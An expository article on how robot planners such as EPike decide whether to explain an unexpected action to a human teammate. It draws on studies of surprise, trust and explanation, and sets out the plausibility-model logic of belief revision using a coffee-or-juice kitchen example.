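# Implicit belief revision in human-agent teams: how planners decide whether to explain an unexpected action first

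## How an action can change what a teammate believes

In implicit belief revision, one member of a team changes a teammate's mind by doing something unexpected, or announcing an unexpected intention, without giving the reason. The teammate has to work out alone what they had wrong. The term comes from Zhang and Williams's *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (2023), an MIT paper about software for robots that work alongside people. In explicit belief revision, one member explains what it believes about the task, and the other changes their mind on hearing it.

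Zhang and Williams illustrate their approach with a small kitchen task. A robot with a manipulator arm fetches a mug or a glass, and a person brews coffee or takes orange juice from the fridge. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, so two of the four possible pairings succeed. Neither partner is in charge, and whoever moves first limits the other's choice. Once the robot has picked up the mug, for example, the person has to make coffee. If both partners know the matching rule, and each knows that the other knows it, they can make the drink without speaking.

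The paper describes three cases in which the person or the robot lacks information. In the first, the person does not know the matching rule and wrongly thinks that any drink can go with any container, so the task fails if they happen to choose the wrong drink. In the second, the person has settled on coffee or juice, but the robot does not know which. This is the mildest case, because the robot will find out if it has time to wait. In the third, the person has already picked up the juice, unaware that the robot cannot reach the glass. No workable pairing remains, so the robot can only explain the constraint and tell the person that the task has failed.

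### Why a team needs the same picture of the plans

The partners in the kitchen need what research on human teams calls shared mental models. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1993 synthesis by Cannon-Bowers and colleagues. The theory is that people coordinate better when they hold compatible views of the task (goals, procedures, constraints) and of one another (roles, expertise, likely behaviour). Compatible views can still differ a good deal. The person making coffee needs to know which pairings work, but not how the arm grips a mug.

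Zhang and Williams use "shared mental model" more narrowly, to mean the set of feasible plans. In the drink task, a plan is little more than a pairing. In the first case, the person's list has four pairings and the robot's has two, so she may choose one that she believes will work but the robot knows will fail.

Such lists diverge most easily in a newly formed team. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines ad hoc teamwork as the problem of designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. (An agent here is anything that chooses actions, whether a person, a robot or a program.) Players in an online game, or searchers on a rescue mission, may have trained separately and follow different conventions without realising it. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two copies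 of the same language model. The copies had to solve a maze by conversation, with about half the cells hidden from each. Nearly all of the 32 models tested did worse in such pairs than alone. In one failed attempt, the first copy gave positions as row then column, and the second read them as column then row. The start (1,1) and goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the opening messages did not expose the mismatch.

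A well-trained team can also lose coordination when a new constraint arises and only some members learn of it. The glass that the robot cannot reach is one such constraint. Zhang had encountered this problem outside the laboratory. According to MIT AeroAstro's *AI assistant monitors teamwork to promote effective collaboration*, she spent part of 2018 on a research cruise mapping underwater terrain around Hawaii, where conditions kept changing and crew members could have different ideas about which tasks remained.

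### What the robot can do about a mismatch

If the robot works out that its partner's list of feasible plans differs from its own, it can adapt by letting her choose and fitting its choice to hers. If she takes the juice, for example, it fetches the glass. She remains mistaken about the matching rule, but this does no harm. Adapting usually means waiting first, and in the second case waiting also reveals which drink she wanted. But waiting doesn't help if the task requires the container before the drink, and if both partners wait for each other, nothing happens. The robot's other option without speaking is to act first, picking up the mug and leaving her to work out why.

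Otherwise the robot can speak. A question ("are you having coffee?") settles the second case but interrupts the person. In the first case, the robot can announce its intention for the team to have coffee and then fetch the mug. The announcement rules out juice for both of them, so the task succeeds even though she may still think that any pairing would have worked. Or the robot can explain that the mug goes with coffee and the glass with juice. The explanation addresses the mistaken belief itself, and Zhang and Williams single it out for tasks in which the robot has to fetch the container first.

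In the planner, adapting and simply acting are both physical steps by the robot, and they differ only in what the person believes at the time. The robot is adapting if it fetches the mug after she has started the coffee, but simply acting if it fetches the mug before she has done anything, when she doesn't know that this commits her to coffee.

Some false beliefs need no response. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026), a system for household assistance, keeps quiet about a person's mistake until it blocks the person's task. In one example, David is wrong about where the apple is. The robot waits until he fails to find it, then takes it out of the refrigerator and hands it to him.

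### Learning something new, being surprised and being told

None of the three original cases shows an implicit belief revision very clearly, and the first shows why. The person thinks every pairing works, so when the robot silently picks up the mug, she has no reason to revise her beliefs. She learns that the container is a mug but not that juice is ruled out, and she may well reach for the juice. An unsurprising action can therefore leave a dangerous mistake uncorrected.

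In the mug case, a variant of the previous example, both partners know the matching rule, but the person wrongly thinks that the mug is unusable and assumes that the robot thinks so too. She expects the robot to pick up the glass, so she expects to pour juice. The robot picks up the mug instead. A sensible partner would not pick up a container it thought useless, so she has to conclude that the robot considers the mug usable and, if she trusts its judgement on such things, that the mug is usable. Through this implicit belief revision, a possibility she had ranked as less likely has become the one she finds most plausible. If the robot had first told her that the mug was usable, she would have reached the same belief explicitly.

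*Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the standard terms for two kinds of belief change. An expansion adds a belief and removes nothing, while a revision adds a belief and removes whatever conflicts with it. Seeing the mug in the first case is an expansion. In the mug case it is a revision, because the person has to drop the belief that the mug is unusable, along with the expectation of juice that rested on it. A person can therefore watch the same robot make the same movement and either learn something new or be surprised.

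An explanation can add a belief where the listener had none or replace one she already held. It can also fail to change her mind, because in Zhang and Williams's model the listener learns from an explanation only that the speaker believes something. If she does not trust the speaker, she may keep her own view.

Intent announcements cause the most confusion here because Zhang and Williams count unexpected ones as implicit even though they are speech. The mug case shows why this makes sense. The person thinks the mug is useless and knows that coffee requires it, so if the robot announces that it wants the team to have coffee, she is as puzzled as if it had reached for the mug. She knows what the robot wants but must still work out why. In the original first case, the same announcement would puzzle nobody.

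Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues tested a related distinction in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*. In their experiment, 16 people each collected coloured blocks with a software agent. In one condition the agent reported only its observations and actions, as in "I'm going to Room C1". In the other it also gave its goal, such as searching the room for an orange block. When the agent gave its goals, people rated their understanding of what it was doing at 6.1 out of 7, against 5.1 when it didn't, but the teams finished no faster (596 seconds on average against 593). Zhang and Williams would not count a goal alone as an explanation, because they require an explanation to state what the agent believes about the constraints on the task. Harbers and colleagues suspected that their task was too simple, since people could usually guess the agent's reasons from its actions.

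A surprising action can also be a good one. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes a user who asks a robot to load the used cups into the dishwasher. The robot is near the table, so the user expects it to collect the cups first. Instead, it goes to open the dishwasher, because it cannot do that with its hands full. The user cannot see that reason from the robot's movement.

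### Theory of mind, planning and the move from Pike to EPike

To foresee any of this, a robot needs a theory of mind, the term Premack and Woodruff introduced in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978) for the capacity to attribute mental states to oneself and to others. Part of that capacity is recognising that someone else can be wrong about a fact, which *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) discusses in terms of first-order false beliefs. To predict surprise in the mug case, the robot must model both what the person believes about the mug and what she believes the robot believes. If she already thought that the robot was mistaken about the mug, she would expect the error and would not be surprised to see the robot reach for one. A machine's "belief" here means only what its model records and what it does on that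 basis.

A planner is a program that searches for actions that lead to a goal. When a task involves a second agent, the planner must also predict what that agent will do, and a person's actions depend on what they believe about the world.

Zhang and Williams started from Pike, a planner that could skip most of this reasoning about beliefs. *Watching and Acting Together* (Levine and Williams, 2018) introduced Pike, which controls a robot during a joint task and infers a person's intentions from her choices. The paper's example is an earlier version of the drink task with the roles swapped. Alice takes a mug or a glass, and the robot fetches coffee grounds or juice. If she takes the mug, the robot infers that she wants coffee, because she would need a glass for juice, and it brings the grounds. Alice has seven minutes before she must leave for work, which is not enough for both coffee and a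 toasted bagel, so the robot also infers that she will have cereal and gets out the milk. Pike works out which combinations of choices can succeed before the task begins, so it can respond quickly once Alice starts to move.

All of these inferences depend on Levine and Williams's assumption that people are rational and "will not knowingly make inconsistent choices". The weakness is that people can make inconsistent choices without knowing it. Pike assumes that the feasible plans are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In the first drink-making case, a robot running Pike may pick up the mug, treat coffee as settled and explain nothing. The person, who doesn't know the matching rule, then takes the juice.

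EPike (Epistemic Pike), Zhang and Williams's 2023 planner, drops that assumption. It still represents a task as constraints on which plans are feasible, but it also tracks which constraints each agent believes in and what each believes about the other's beliefs. After observing an action, it updates this record, simulates how the next few steps might go, and then acts, speaks or waits. In her doctoral thesis, *Effective Teamwork Using a Theory of Mind Over Plans*, Zhang argues that beliefs about plans are the right thing to track. Earlier systems that dealt with mismatched beliefs mostly modelled beliefs about states of the world, such as where an object is, whereas people in the middle of a task are thinking about what will get it done. EPike assumes that everyone sees every action. The thesis relaxes this assumption in a second program, TARS, which coordinates a team from outside and steps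 in when the risk of failure passes a set threshold.

Williams illustrated good teamwork to MIT AeroAstro with an example that involves hardly any talking. One parent sees the other serving breakfast in a bathrobe and knows to shower quickly and get the children out of the door. By that standard, a robot that explained each of its movements would be a poor partner, and EPike accordingly penalizes communication. The decision is difficult when the teammate does not expect the useful next step. The planner can take the step and leave her to make sense of it, or explain it first. Zhang and Williams assume that teammates do not wish to surprise one another, and they give a surprising action a score of zero, so that EPike explains before it acts.

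## Why an agent should avoid surprising a teammate

Zhang and Williams give no argument for their assumption that teammates do not wish to surprise one another. The assumption matters because EPike gives a surprising action a score of zero, the same score it gives a failed task. In the mug case, the robot could pick up the mug without explaining, and the person could work out that the mug is usable, make coffee and finish the drink. EPike rates that no higher than a drink that never gets made. Such a harsh rating makes sense only if surprise does a team real damage, and if that damage outweighs the effort of explaining things the teammate would have worked out alone.

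### The earlier argument from SRI

The idea of explaining actions to prevent surprise is older than EPike. *Explanation to Avert Surprise* (Gervasio, Myers and colleagues, 2018) proposed that surprise should be a machine's main reason for explaining itself. The idea came to the researchers at SRI International while they were building software agents for mixed teams of people and machines. When an agent suddenly turned away from its destination, their first thought was almost always that it had malfunctioned. On closer inspection, they found there was a good reason, such as a more urgent task elsewhere. Users who had not built the agents would presumably be even quicker to suspect a fault.

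Gervasio and colleagues want the explanation to come before the action. In their example, a firefighting drone warns its supervisor that it is about to divert to a fire that is growing faster than expected. The warning spares her some alarm and lets her overrule the drone, perhaps by keeping it on its original target and sending another to the new fire. Likewise, if the kitchen robot were the one in error because its camera had missed a crack in the mug, an explanation would let the person point out the crack before the robot picked the mug up.

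The SRI group listed seven situations in which an agent is likely to surprise someone:

- It departs from its own past behaviour.
- It responds to rare circumstances.
- It acts on information the person lacks.
- It goes against a stated preference.
- It picks one of several equally good options.
- It changes its plan.
- It takes an indirect route.

The mug case is an example of the person lacking information. The list relies on common sense about what teammates expect of each other, whereas EPike requires a model of what this particular teammate believes.

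The group's own evidence was slight. Four people looked at snapshots of an invented firefighting and rescue mission and tried to understand what the drones were doing. They could ask basic questions in both conditions, and in one they also received pop-up explanations of certain decisions in advance. All four found the advance explanations useful, but the paper reports no measurements of trust or performance.

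### An action shows a disagreement but not its cause

When the robot picks up the mug, the person learns that she was wrong about something, but she doesn't know what. The mug may be usable after all. The robot may have failed to notice that the mug is unusable, in which case she should stop it. The robot may not know that juice needs a glass, or it may only be clearing the counter. She will make coffee only if she chooses the right explanation.

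In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues work through a similar puzzle. A household robot puts a birthday cake on the patio table, and its owner asks why. She already knows that the cake has to stay cool. She may not know that it is too big for the fridge, or she may know this but still think a patio is no place for a cake, or she may not have noticed that it is colder outside than indoors. Each possibility calls for a different answer. The paper focuses on the robot, which has to guess which part of its reasoning she is missing. If the owner watches and says nothing, she has to make the same kind of guess about the robot.

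In EPike's logic, observers learn from an action only that the agent believes the step is feasible, whereas an explanation identifies a particular constraint. If the agent acts without explaining, an observer's conclusion depends on which of the remaining possibilities she finds most plausible.

If the robot's model has that ranking right, the robot can predict her conclusion, and the ambiguity does no harm. But a robot will seldom have much evidence about how someone ranks possibilities she has not yet had reason to consider. One reason to explain first is that an explanation depends less on this part of the model, which may be wrong, although she still has to trust the robot's judgement.

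### The work of making sense of a surprise

Even a teammate who reaches the right conclusion has to put some effort into it. In *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, Foster and Keane theorize that the feeling of surprise is a person's own estimate of how much mental work it takes to explain an event. They suggest that Margaret Thatcher's death surprised people less than Michael Jackson's because her age and declining health explained it at once. Across eight experiments, the difficulty of explaining an outcome was the best predictor of how surprising people found it. People were less surprised when they had a partial explanation and more surprised when they had to find several explanations instead of one.

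The main rival theories define surprise by probability, treating an event as surprising because it was unlikely or contradicted an expectation. EPike's test is closer to these, since it checks whether an action promotes a possibility that the observer had ranked lower. It can therefore give a different result from Foster and Keane's theory. Suppose that, as the robot reaches for the mug, the person notices that someone has mended its handle. The action still contradicts what she expected, but she can explain it at a glance, so Foster and Keane would predict very little surprise. EPike would apply the same penalty however easily she could explain the action.

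An explanation can also cause surprise. In an example that Foster and Keane borrow from education research, two friends are watching American football when a player punts on third down. The friend who knows little about the game is not surprised until the other explains how odd the punt was. Similarly, the person in the original drink task does not know the matching rule. Hearing it may well surprise her more than anything the robot does, but it will save the drink. A team should therefore not try to minimise surprise for its own sake.

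Someone puzzling over a robot also has less attention for her own work. Rosenthal and Carter (2021) gave supervisors a separate task while a robot worked autonomously, and measured how willing they were to work on that task. Explaining how the robot would behave helped counteract the effect of its novelty. The explanation was a general briefing about an unfamiliar robot, so the study supports explaining in advance but did not isolate how much attention a single odd action takes.

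A surprised teammate also needs time to work out what is happening, and the rest of the team may not wait. In the mug case, the person expects to pour juice, and she may be lifting the carton out of the fridge as the robot's gripper closes on the mug. She would have worked out the truth a few seconds later, but by then no workable pairing is left. EPike's model cannot represent this delay, because it updates her beliefs as soon as the robot acts. A score of zero roughly compensates for the omission. This may be the best reason for so severe a penalty, since a brief delay can make the whole task fail. It is also the least tested reason, because most studies of surprise ask people to read about a robot or watch one on video, so their surprise cannot disrupt a task.

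### What surprise does to trust

In *Cognitive Models Predicting Surprise in Robot Operators*, Reitter, Xu and colleagues describe how a surprised operator might lose trust in the robot and begin to micro-manage it, so that the team loses the benefit of a robot that can act alone. They present this as the problem their project was meant to solve, not as something they had measured.

The most direct test is *Explanations and trust* (Lyons, Hamdan and Vo, 2023), in which 148 people watched online videos of a search-and-rescue robot that followed its planned path in one search and departed from it in the next. After the departure, viewers trusted the robot less and gave it lower ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity. They also held the robot more responsible and its human partner less. The robot and its partner had a debriefing after each search, and the one after the departure varied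 across four explanation conditions. Trust fell least when the robot's explanation for leaving the path showed that it was aware of its surroundings. Because the explanations came after the departure, the experiment cannot show whether a warning would have prevented the loss of trust.

In *When Robots Say No*, Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) tracked the trust of 38 participants as they played a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot did not come when the player called, because it was helping someone else evacuate. It told half of the players only "I'm busy" and gave the other half the reason. Thirty seconds later it was available again. On a 1-to-10 scale, average trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 among players who got no reason, and from 7.95 to 4.74 among those who did. By the end of the game it had recovered to 6.21 in the first group and 7.89 in the second.

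The explanation thus did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but trust recovered further with it. Results were less encouraging on a longer questionnaire that players completed before and after the game, where average scores fell by 6.4 points without the explanation and 5.8 with it. The game also doesn't isolate the effect of surprise, because a player who needs help with a fire has other reasons to resent a refusal.

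Openness seems to help after real errors too. *Believing in BERT* (2016) compared a reliable robot with two that had trouble handing things over. People rated the one that apologised and showed regret above the less communicative one, which nobody chose as their favourite. Self-reported trust did not differ significantly between the apologetic robot and the reliable one. An apology would not suit the mug case, though, because that robot has made no mistake.

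### What people say they want: the kitchen survey

The best evidence that surprise makes people want an explanation is the survey behind the dishwasher example. Wang and colleagues recruited 33 students, doctoral researchers and faculty members, most aged 25 to 34. Each participant saw a still picture of a kitchen with a robot and read short descriptions of household tasks in which the robot did something likely to surprise them. Each person answered at least three of the six scenarios, for a total of 120 responses. For each scenario, participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they would like the robot to explain its action, and rated the usefulness of six possible explanations.

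Each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). Odds are the chance of wanting an explanation divided by the chance of not wanting one, so the chance itself did not triple. If the analysis used the original rating scale, the published figures imply that about 42% of people who were not at all surprised wanted an explanation, compared with about 71% at a rating of 2 and 89% at a rating of 3. Surprise is therefore a good predictor, but many people who were not surprised also wanted an explanation.

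The six kinds of explanation received very different ratings for usefulness, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| What the explanation contained | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | 4.38 | 0.87 |
| Key contextual factors and a redundant action | 4.06 | 1.01 |
| Extensive current beliefs | 3.88 | 1.09 |
| Extensive current intentions | 3.34 | 1.20 |
| A high-level goal | 1.59 | 0.89 |
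| The specific action | 1.53 | 0.88 |

People wanted to hear about the circumstance that made the difference, which in the dishwasher example is the closed door. They had little use for a statement of the action or the overall goal, and they rated a good explanation somewhat lower when it included extra detail. These ratings are consistent with Zhang and Williams's decision not to count a stated goal as an explanation.

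The survey cannot show that surprise causes the wish for an explanation, because the researchers did not vary surprise independently of other factors. A confusingly written scenario could have led participants to report both more surprise and a stronger wish for an explanation. Each of the 33 participants gave three to six responses, and responses from the same person tend to be similar. The published analysis reports no adjustment for this, so the interval is probably too narrow. Every scenario contained a probable surprise, so the survey has no routine actions for comparison.

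A written scenario also leaves out much of what matters to a planner. The text draws attention to the odd action, which a busy cook might not notice. Readers were not doing a task that the robot could interrupt, so they lost nothing by asking for an explanation. The survey did not measure trust or teamwork, and it had no question about whether people would prefer to hear the explanation before or after the action.

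Another study shows more clearly the problem with asking people whether they want an explanation when they give up nothing by saying yes. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a video of a robot failing to hand over a cup. They did not know that the cup was slightly out of reach. The researchers varied how much the robot's movements revealed and whether it shook its head. Participants thought it should explain itself in all six conditions. If people say yes regardless, a planner cannot use their answers to decide which explanations are worth an interruption.

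Unlike that robot, the one in the mug case has not failed. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) is more relevant to it because the paper separates unexpected behaviour from failure. People wanted reasons in both situations, but after a failure they wanted to know how to fix the machine, and after unexpected behaviour they wanted to understand how the machine saw the world.

### Explaining always, on request or never

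Wang and colleagues cite a search-and-rescue experiment as evidence that well-timed explanations improve team performance. The experiment, by Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, only weakly supports that claim. It used a simulated collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. Each of 60 participants watched a live video feed from a robot and marked victims and structural changes on a map, while a trained researcher secretly controlled the robot. In each of two 20-minute missions, the robot met four blocked routes and four unexpected openings, which made it depart from the agreed plan.

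Chiou and colleagues assigned 15 people to each of four conditions. The robot always explained its unexpected actions in one condition, never explained them in another, and explained them only when asked in the other two. In one of those two, participants had practised asking the robot questions during training. The researchers added this condition because most people in the pilot test had not asked the robot for anything.

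Condition had no significant effect on the share of victims that teams identified correctly (p = 0.73), the accuracy of their maps (p = 0.14) or their workload (p = 0.42). Trust did not differ either. In pairwise comparisons between conditions, people whose robot always explained drew more accurate maps than people trained to ask questions, but not more accurate maps than people whose robot never explained. This difference is weak evidence because the overall effect on map accuracy was not significant.

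The paper also reports that teams did best with a moderate number of explanations. That result comes from a separate analysis of the chat messages, which counted an explanation only when it answered a question. It is therefore weak evidence about explanations that a robot gives without being asked.

One plausible reason for the lack of an effect is that participants shared the robot's view and could usually see why it turned away from a pile of debris. The researchers had assumed that every change of plan would need explaining and had not checked beforehand whether people found these changes puzzling. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about baffling actions, but it does suggest that a team gains little from explaining every change of plan when people can already see the reason.

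Volunteering explanations did have one benefit. Participants whose robot always explained asked it for less information than those in any other condition, and they did not report a higher workload. Chiou and colleagues had worried that constant messages might overload people, but they also pointed out that asking takes work, because a person has to notice what she needs, put it into words, send the question, watch for the reply and take it in.

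The silence in the pilot test is another reason not to wait for a teammate to ask. Krause and Vossen (2020) make the same point in *When to explain*, a survey of situations that call for explanation. They suggest that an agent should also look for signs of confusion, such as lowered eyebrows or an "um". However, these signs appear only after the teammate has been surprised.

A better test of EPike's approach would compare a robot that explains everything with one that explains only what is likely to surprise. Reitter and colleagues designed such an experiment with 40 participants, who would monitor a robot while doing a second task that drew their eyes away. The four conditions were no explanations, explanations on request, constant commentary, and explanations only when a model of the operator predicted surprise. They expected participants to perform best at both tasks in the last condition,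 because constant commentary can distract and overload people. They published the design before they finished collecting results.

### When a surprise does little harm

Some surprises hardly matter because the teammate has no decision that depends on them. The user who sees the robot open the dishwasher before it collects the cups may be puzzled, but she doesn't need to do anything. Within a minute the robot is loading cups through the open door, and she can see why it opened the door first. An explanation would save her a little thought but interrupt her.

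A surprise can be useful. Foster and Keane review evidence that surprise directs attention to whatever a person had wrong and can help her remember the correction. People also tend to learn material better when they explain it to themselves, so someone who works with the same robot every day might benefit from occasionally working out why it did something. But the research Foster and Keane review also shows that self-explanation can lead people to overgeneralize. If a person decides that the robot ignores damaged crockery, when in fact someone has mended this one mug, that belief will mislead her next time.

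In an emergency, stopping to explain may do more harm than the confusion it prevents. If a pan catches fire, the robot should cover it before correcting the cook's beliefs about where the lid is. A planner that always scores unexplained surprising actions as zero cannot allow this exception.

In ordinary tasks, the penalty may hinder the robot less than it first appears, because the robot can often do what its teammate expects. In the mug case, the robot can fetch the glass if it is within reach and either drink will do. The person then pours juice, as she had planned, and the task succeeds without surprise or explanation. The robot doesn't have to choose between surprising her and explaining unless it needs the mug, for instance because the glass is out of reach.

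## Modelling what a teammate believes and would believe next

In the mug case, if the robot knows what the person believes now, it can predict that she will reach for the juice. To predict what she will do after it picks up the mug, it also has to know what she would believe instead, which a list of her current beliefs does not include.

The gap appears in a simple model of belief. An agent considers a set of worlds possible, each a complete way things might be, and believes whatever holds in all of them. When it learns a fact, it discards the worlds in which the fact is false. Van Benthem and Smets (2015) point out in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change* that this goes badly wrong when the fact contradicts a belief. Suppose the person considers only worlds in which the mug is unusable. If she learns that it is usable, she has no worlds left. It is then trivially true that all her remaining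 worlds contain coffee, and also that they all contain juice, so she believes everything. Real people don't start believing everything when they learn they were wrong, so the model needs worlds that the person does not currently believe in but could fall back on.

### Worlds and rankings

A plausibility model supplies those extra worlds and ranks them. Zhang and Williams build on the version in Baltag and Smets's *A Qualitative Theory of Dynamic Interactive Belief Revision* (2008). The model consists of a set of worlds, a record of what is true in each, and a ranking for each agent of which worlds are more plausible, with ties allowed. An agent does not rank two worlds against each other if it can tell them apart, because whenever one is true, the agent rules the other out. Each agent's ranking therefore applies only within groups of worlds that the agent cannot tell apart.

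An agent believes a statement, at a given world, if the statement holds in all the top-ranked worlds of that world's group. Nested belief uses the same rule twice. The robot believes that the person believes the drink will be juice if, at each of the robot's top-ranked worlds, all of *her* top-ranked worlds contain juice. For a conditional belief, one first sets aside the worlds in which the given fact is false and then looks at the top of what remains. In symbols, agent *a* believes φ given ψ at world *w* if and only if

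minₐ([ψ] ∩ ccₐ(*w*)) ⊆ [φ]

Here [ψ] is the set of worlds in which ψ holds, and ccₐ(*w*) is the set of worlds that *a* considers possible at *w*, however implausible. The operator minₐ selects the most plausible worlds in a given set. Ordinary belief is the special case in which ψ is always true. A single plausibility ranking therefore determines both what a person believes now and what she would believe if she learned something new.

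The direction of the ranking symbol varies between papers, which matters when combining their formulas. Zhang and Williams write *w* ≤ *v* when *w* is at least as plausible as *v*, while van Benthem and Smets use the opposite convention.

### Worlds as sets of constraints

EPike represents a world as a set of constraints on plans, whereas many such models represent it as a list of facts. The drink task has two choices, the container and the drink, and a yes-or-no variable for each physical step. One constraint is the matching rule, and another is that if the robot has picked up the mug, the container is the mug.

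A world *contains* a constraint if the set lists it explicitly, and *entails* a constraint if it follows logically from the set. A constraint is *satisfiable* in a world if adding it would cause no contradiction, meaning that the world does not entail its negation. For example, a world that contains the matching rule and a constraint ruling out the glass entails coffee without containing it, and juice is not satisfiable. In a world with only the matching rule, coffee and juice are both satisfiable, and the world entails neither.

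EPike uses satisfiability to decide whether a step is feasible, but it explains only in terms of what a world contains. The team's need to have coffee is usually what has to be explained, and the constraint on the glass is the reason for it.

The same sets record progress. When the robot picks up the mug, EPike adds a constraint recording that step, and the set then entails that the person will take the coffee. If the person takes the juice anyway, the set becomes contradictory, and EPike detects that the task has failed. Steps taken in the wrong order also produce a contradiction, for example when the container has to come first but the person takes the coffee before the robot has moved. However, Zhang and Williams assume that partners disagree only about the constraints on choices, so the model does not cover a person who is mistaken about the order of the steps.

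### The mug case as a model

The mug case needs at least two worlds, and both contain the matching rule.

| | World 1 (true) | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mug | Usable | Unusable |
| Glass | Out of reach | In reach |
| Constraint besides the matching rule | The container is not the glass | The container is not the mug |
| Only feasible pairing | Mug and coffee | Glass and juice |
| Person's ranking | Second | First |

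No separate constraint covers whether the mug is usable. The robot can use it in World 1 because nothing in that set rules it out.

The robot can tell the two worlds apart, so at World 1 it considers only World 1 possible and believes the drink must be coffee. The person cannot tell them apart, so her group contains both worlds. World 2 is at the top of that group, so she believes the drink must be juice. The robot believes that she believes this, because she does believe it at World 1, the only world the robot considers possible.

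Her beliefs about the robot depend on what it would believe in her top-ranked world, World 2. There, the robot would consider only World 2 possible, so it would believe the mug contains juice. She therefore believes that the robot agrees with her about the mug. Nobody had to enter this assumption separately, since it follows from the robot's ability to tell the worlds apart.

Suppose she learned that the robot considers picking up the mug feasible. That is true only at World 1, so she would believe that the mug is usable and that the drink must be coffee. She would also believe that the glass is out of reach, although picking up a mug doesn't show where the glass is. She would have to believe this because the model leaves out two of the four combinations of usable or unusable mug and reachable or unreachable glass.

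The omission is harmless for this drink, since she makes coffee either way. But if the team then made a second drink, the robot would wrongly assume that she already knew about the glass. The designer can fix this by adding a world in which the mug is usable and the glass is in reach, and ranking it between the other two. However, each additional independent fact in doubt can double the number of worlds, so the designer of a realistic task has to leave some out.

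### What an action does to the model

EPike describes an action by a precondition and an effect. For a physical step, the precondition is that the agent taking it believes the step is feasible, and the effect is the constraint that the step has happened. To update the model, EPike checks the precondition in every world, drops the worlds that fail it and adds the effect to the rest. The remaining worlds keep their order.

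When the robot picks up the mug, World 1 passes the check but World 2 fails, because in World 2 the robot would believe that the mug was ruled out. The person is left with only World 1, which still entails coffee with the new constraint added.

If the robot instead announces that it wants the team to have coffee, the precondition is that it believes coffee is satisfiable, which is again false at World 2. If it explains that the mug is usable, the only precondition is that it believes what it says. World 2 is eliminated in every case, so in a model this small the person ends up with the same belief about the mug whether the robot acts, announces or explains, although only the explanation counts as explicit belief revision.

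Zhang and Williams leave the general form of the update to earlier papers. Andersen, Bolander and Jensen (2013), in *Don't Plan for the Unexpected*, give it for a single agent. An action may consist of several possible events, which the agent ranks by plausibility, as it does worlds. Each new world pairs an old world with an event whose precondition holds there. A pair ranks above another if its event is more plausible, and the old ranking of worlds only breaks ties. Baltag and Smets call this the action-priority update because new information takes priority over prior beliefs.

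Andersen and colleagues give the example of a woman paying for a beer with a debit card. She thinks her account is probably empty. The card reader normally accepts the payment if the account has money and refuses it otherwise. She thinks a malfunction is possible but less plausible. If the payment goes through, she learns she was wrong about the account.

Suppose instead that she believes the account has money, and the card reader refuses the card. Either the account is empty and the reader works, or the account has money and the reader has failed. The first explanation contains the more plausible event, so she concludes that the account is empty. The priority is strong enough that the rule gives this result however confident she was about the money, because a ranking records only which of two worlds is more plausible, not by how much.

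EPike has no event for malfunctions such as a faulty card reader. Every physical step implies that the agent thought it was feasible, so the modelled person can never conclude that the robot's gripper closed on the mug by accident.

A robot that plans ahead also has to distinguish what a person expects before an action from what she will believe after it. Bolander and Grosinger, in *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models*, describe Hanna, who is about to taste the contents of a sugar dispenser that holds salt. She expects sugar but will know it is salt once she tastes it. Their model represents both facts together by adding a second relation that records which worlds she will still be unable to tell apart afterwards. EPike instead computes a new model for each step it simulates, so her expectation stays in the old model and her later belief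 appears in the new one.

### Rules for rational revision

An update can be well defined without being reasonable. The usual standard for a reasonable update is the AGM rules, which Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson published in 1985. After a revision, the agent should believe the new information. If it conflicts with nothing she believed, she should add it without giving up any beliefs. Her beliefs should be consistent unless the information contradicts itself, and equivalent wordings should give the same result. Darwiche and Pearl added rules for repeated revision in 1997. One of them implies that a person who hears that the mug is broken, and then that it is fine, should end up with the same beliefs as if she had heard only the second message.

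Even the requirement to believe new information causes problems when that information is about beliefs. If the robot tells the person "the mug is usable and you don't believe it", the sentence is true when the robot says it but becomes false once she accepts it. Van Benthem and Smets also note that the requirement strongly favours the latest message, which can override long experience to the contrary.

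The rules describe how one agent revises its beliefs about facts. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, examined whether the rules also apply when a single model represents the beliefs of several agents. They restated the rules for that setting and constructed a revision method that satisfies all of them, including those for repeated revision, provided that the single-agent method it builds on satisfies the original rules.

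That result offers limited reassurance, because another of their methods satisfies all the restated AGM rules in a drastic way. When new information contradicts an agent's belief, the method erases every agent's beliefs about the facts and then adds the new information. If the robot corrected its own mistake about the mug, the person would forget the matching rule. Thielscher and Son present this method to show that the rules are compatible with one another, but call it too strong for practical use.

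Their rules also constrain only what each agent believes about the facts, not its beliefs about other agents' beliefs (nested beliefs). The mug case depends on a nested belief. A designer who has checked a planner against the rules still has to check how it handles these beliefs.

### Where the ranking comes from, and what happens if it is wrong

EPike takes the ranking as an input, and Zhang and Williams do not say how a robot should obtain it. They assume only that the true situation is among the possibilities in the model. A designer could start from what the person has seen. If she saw the mug with a broken handle last week and has not looked since, World 2 belongs at the top of the ranking. Questions and past behaviour can also reveal what she believes now, but they seldom reveal how she ranks the alternatives.

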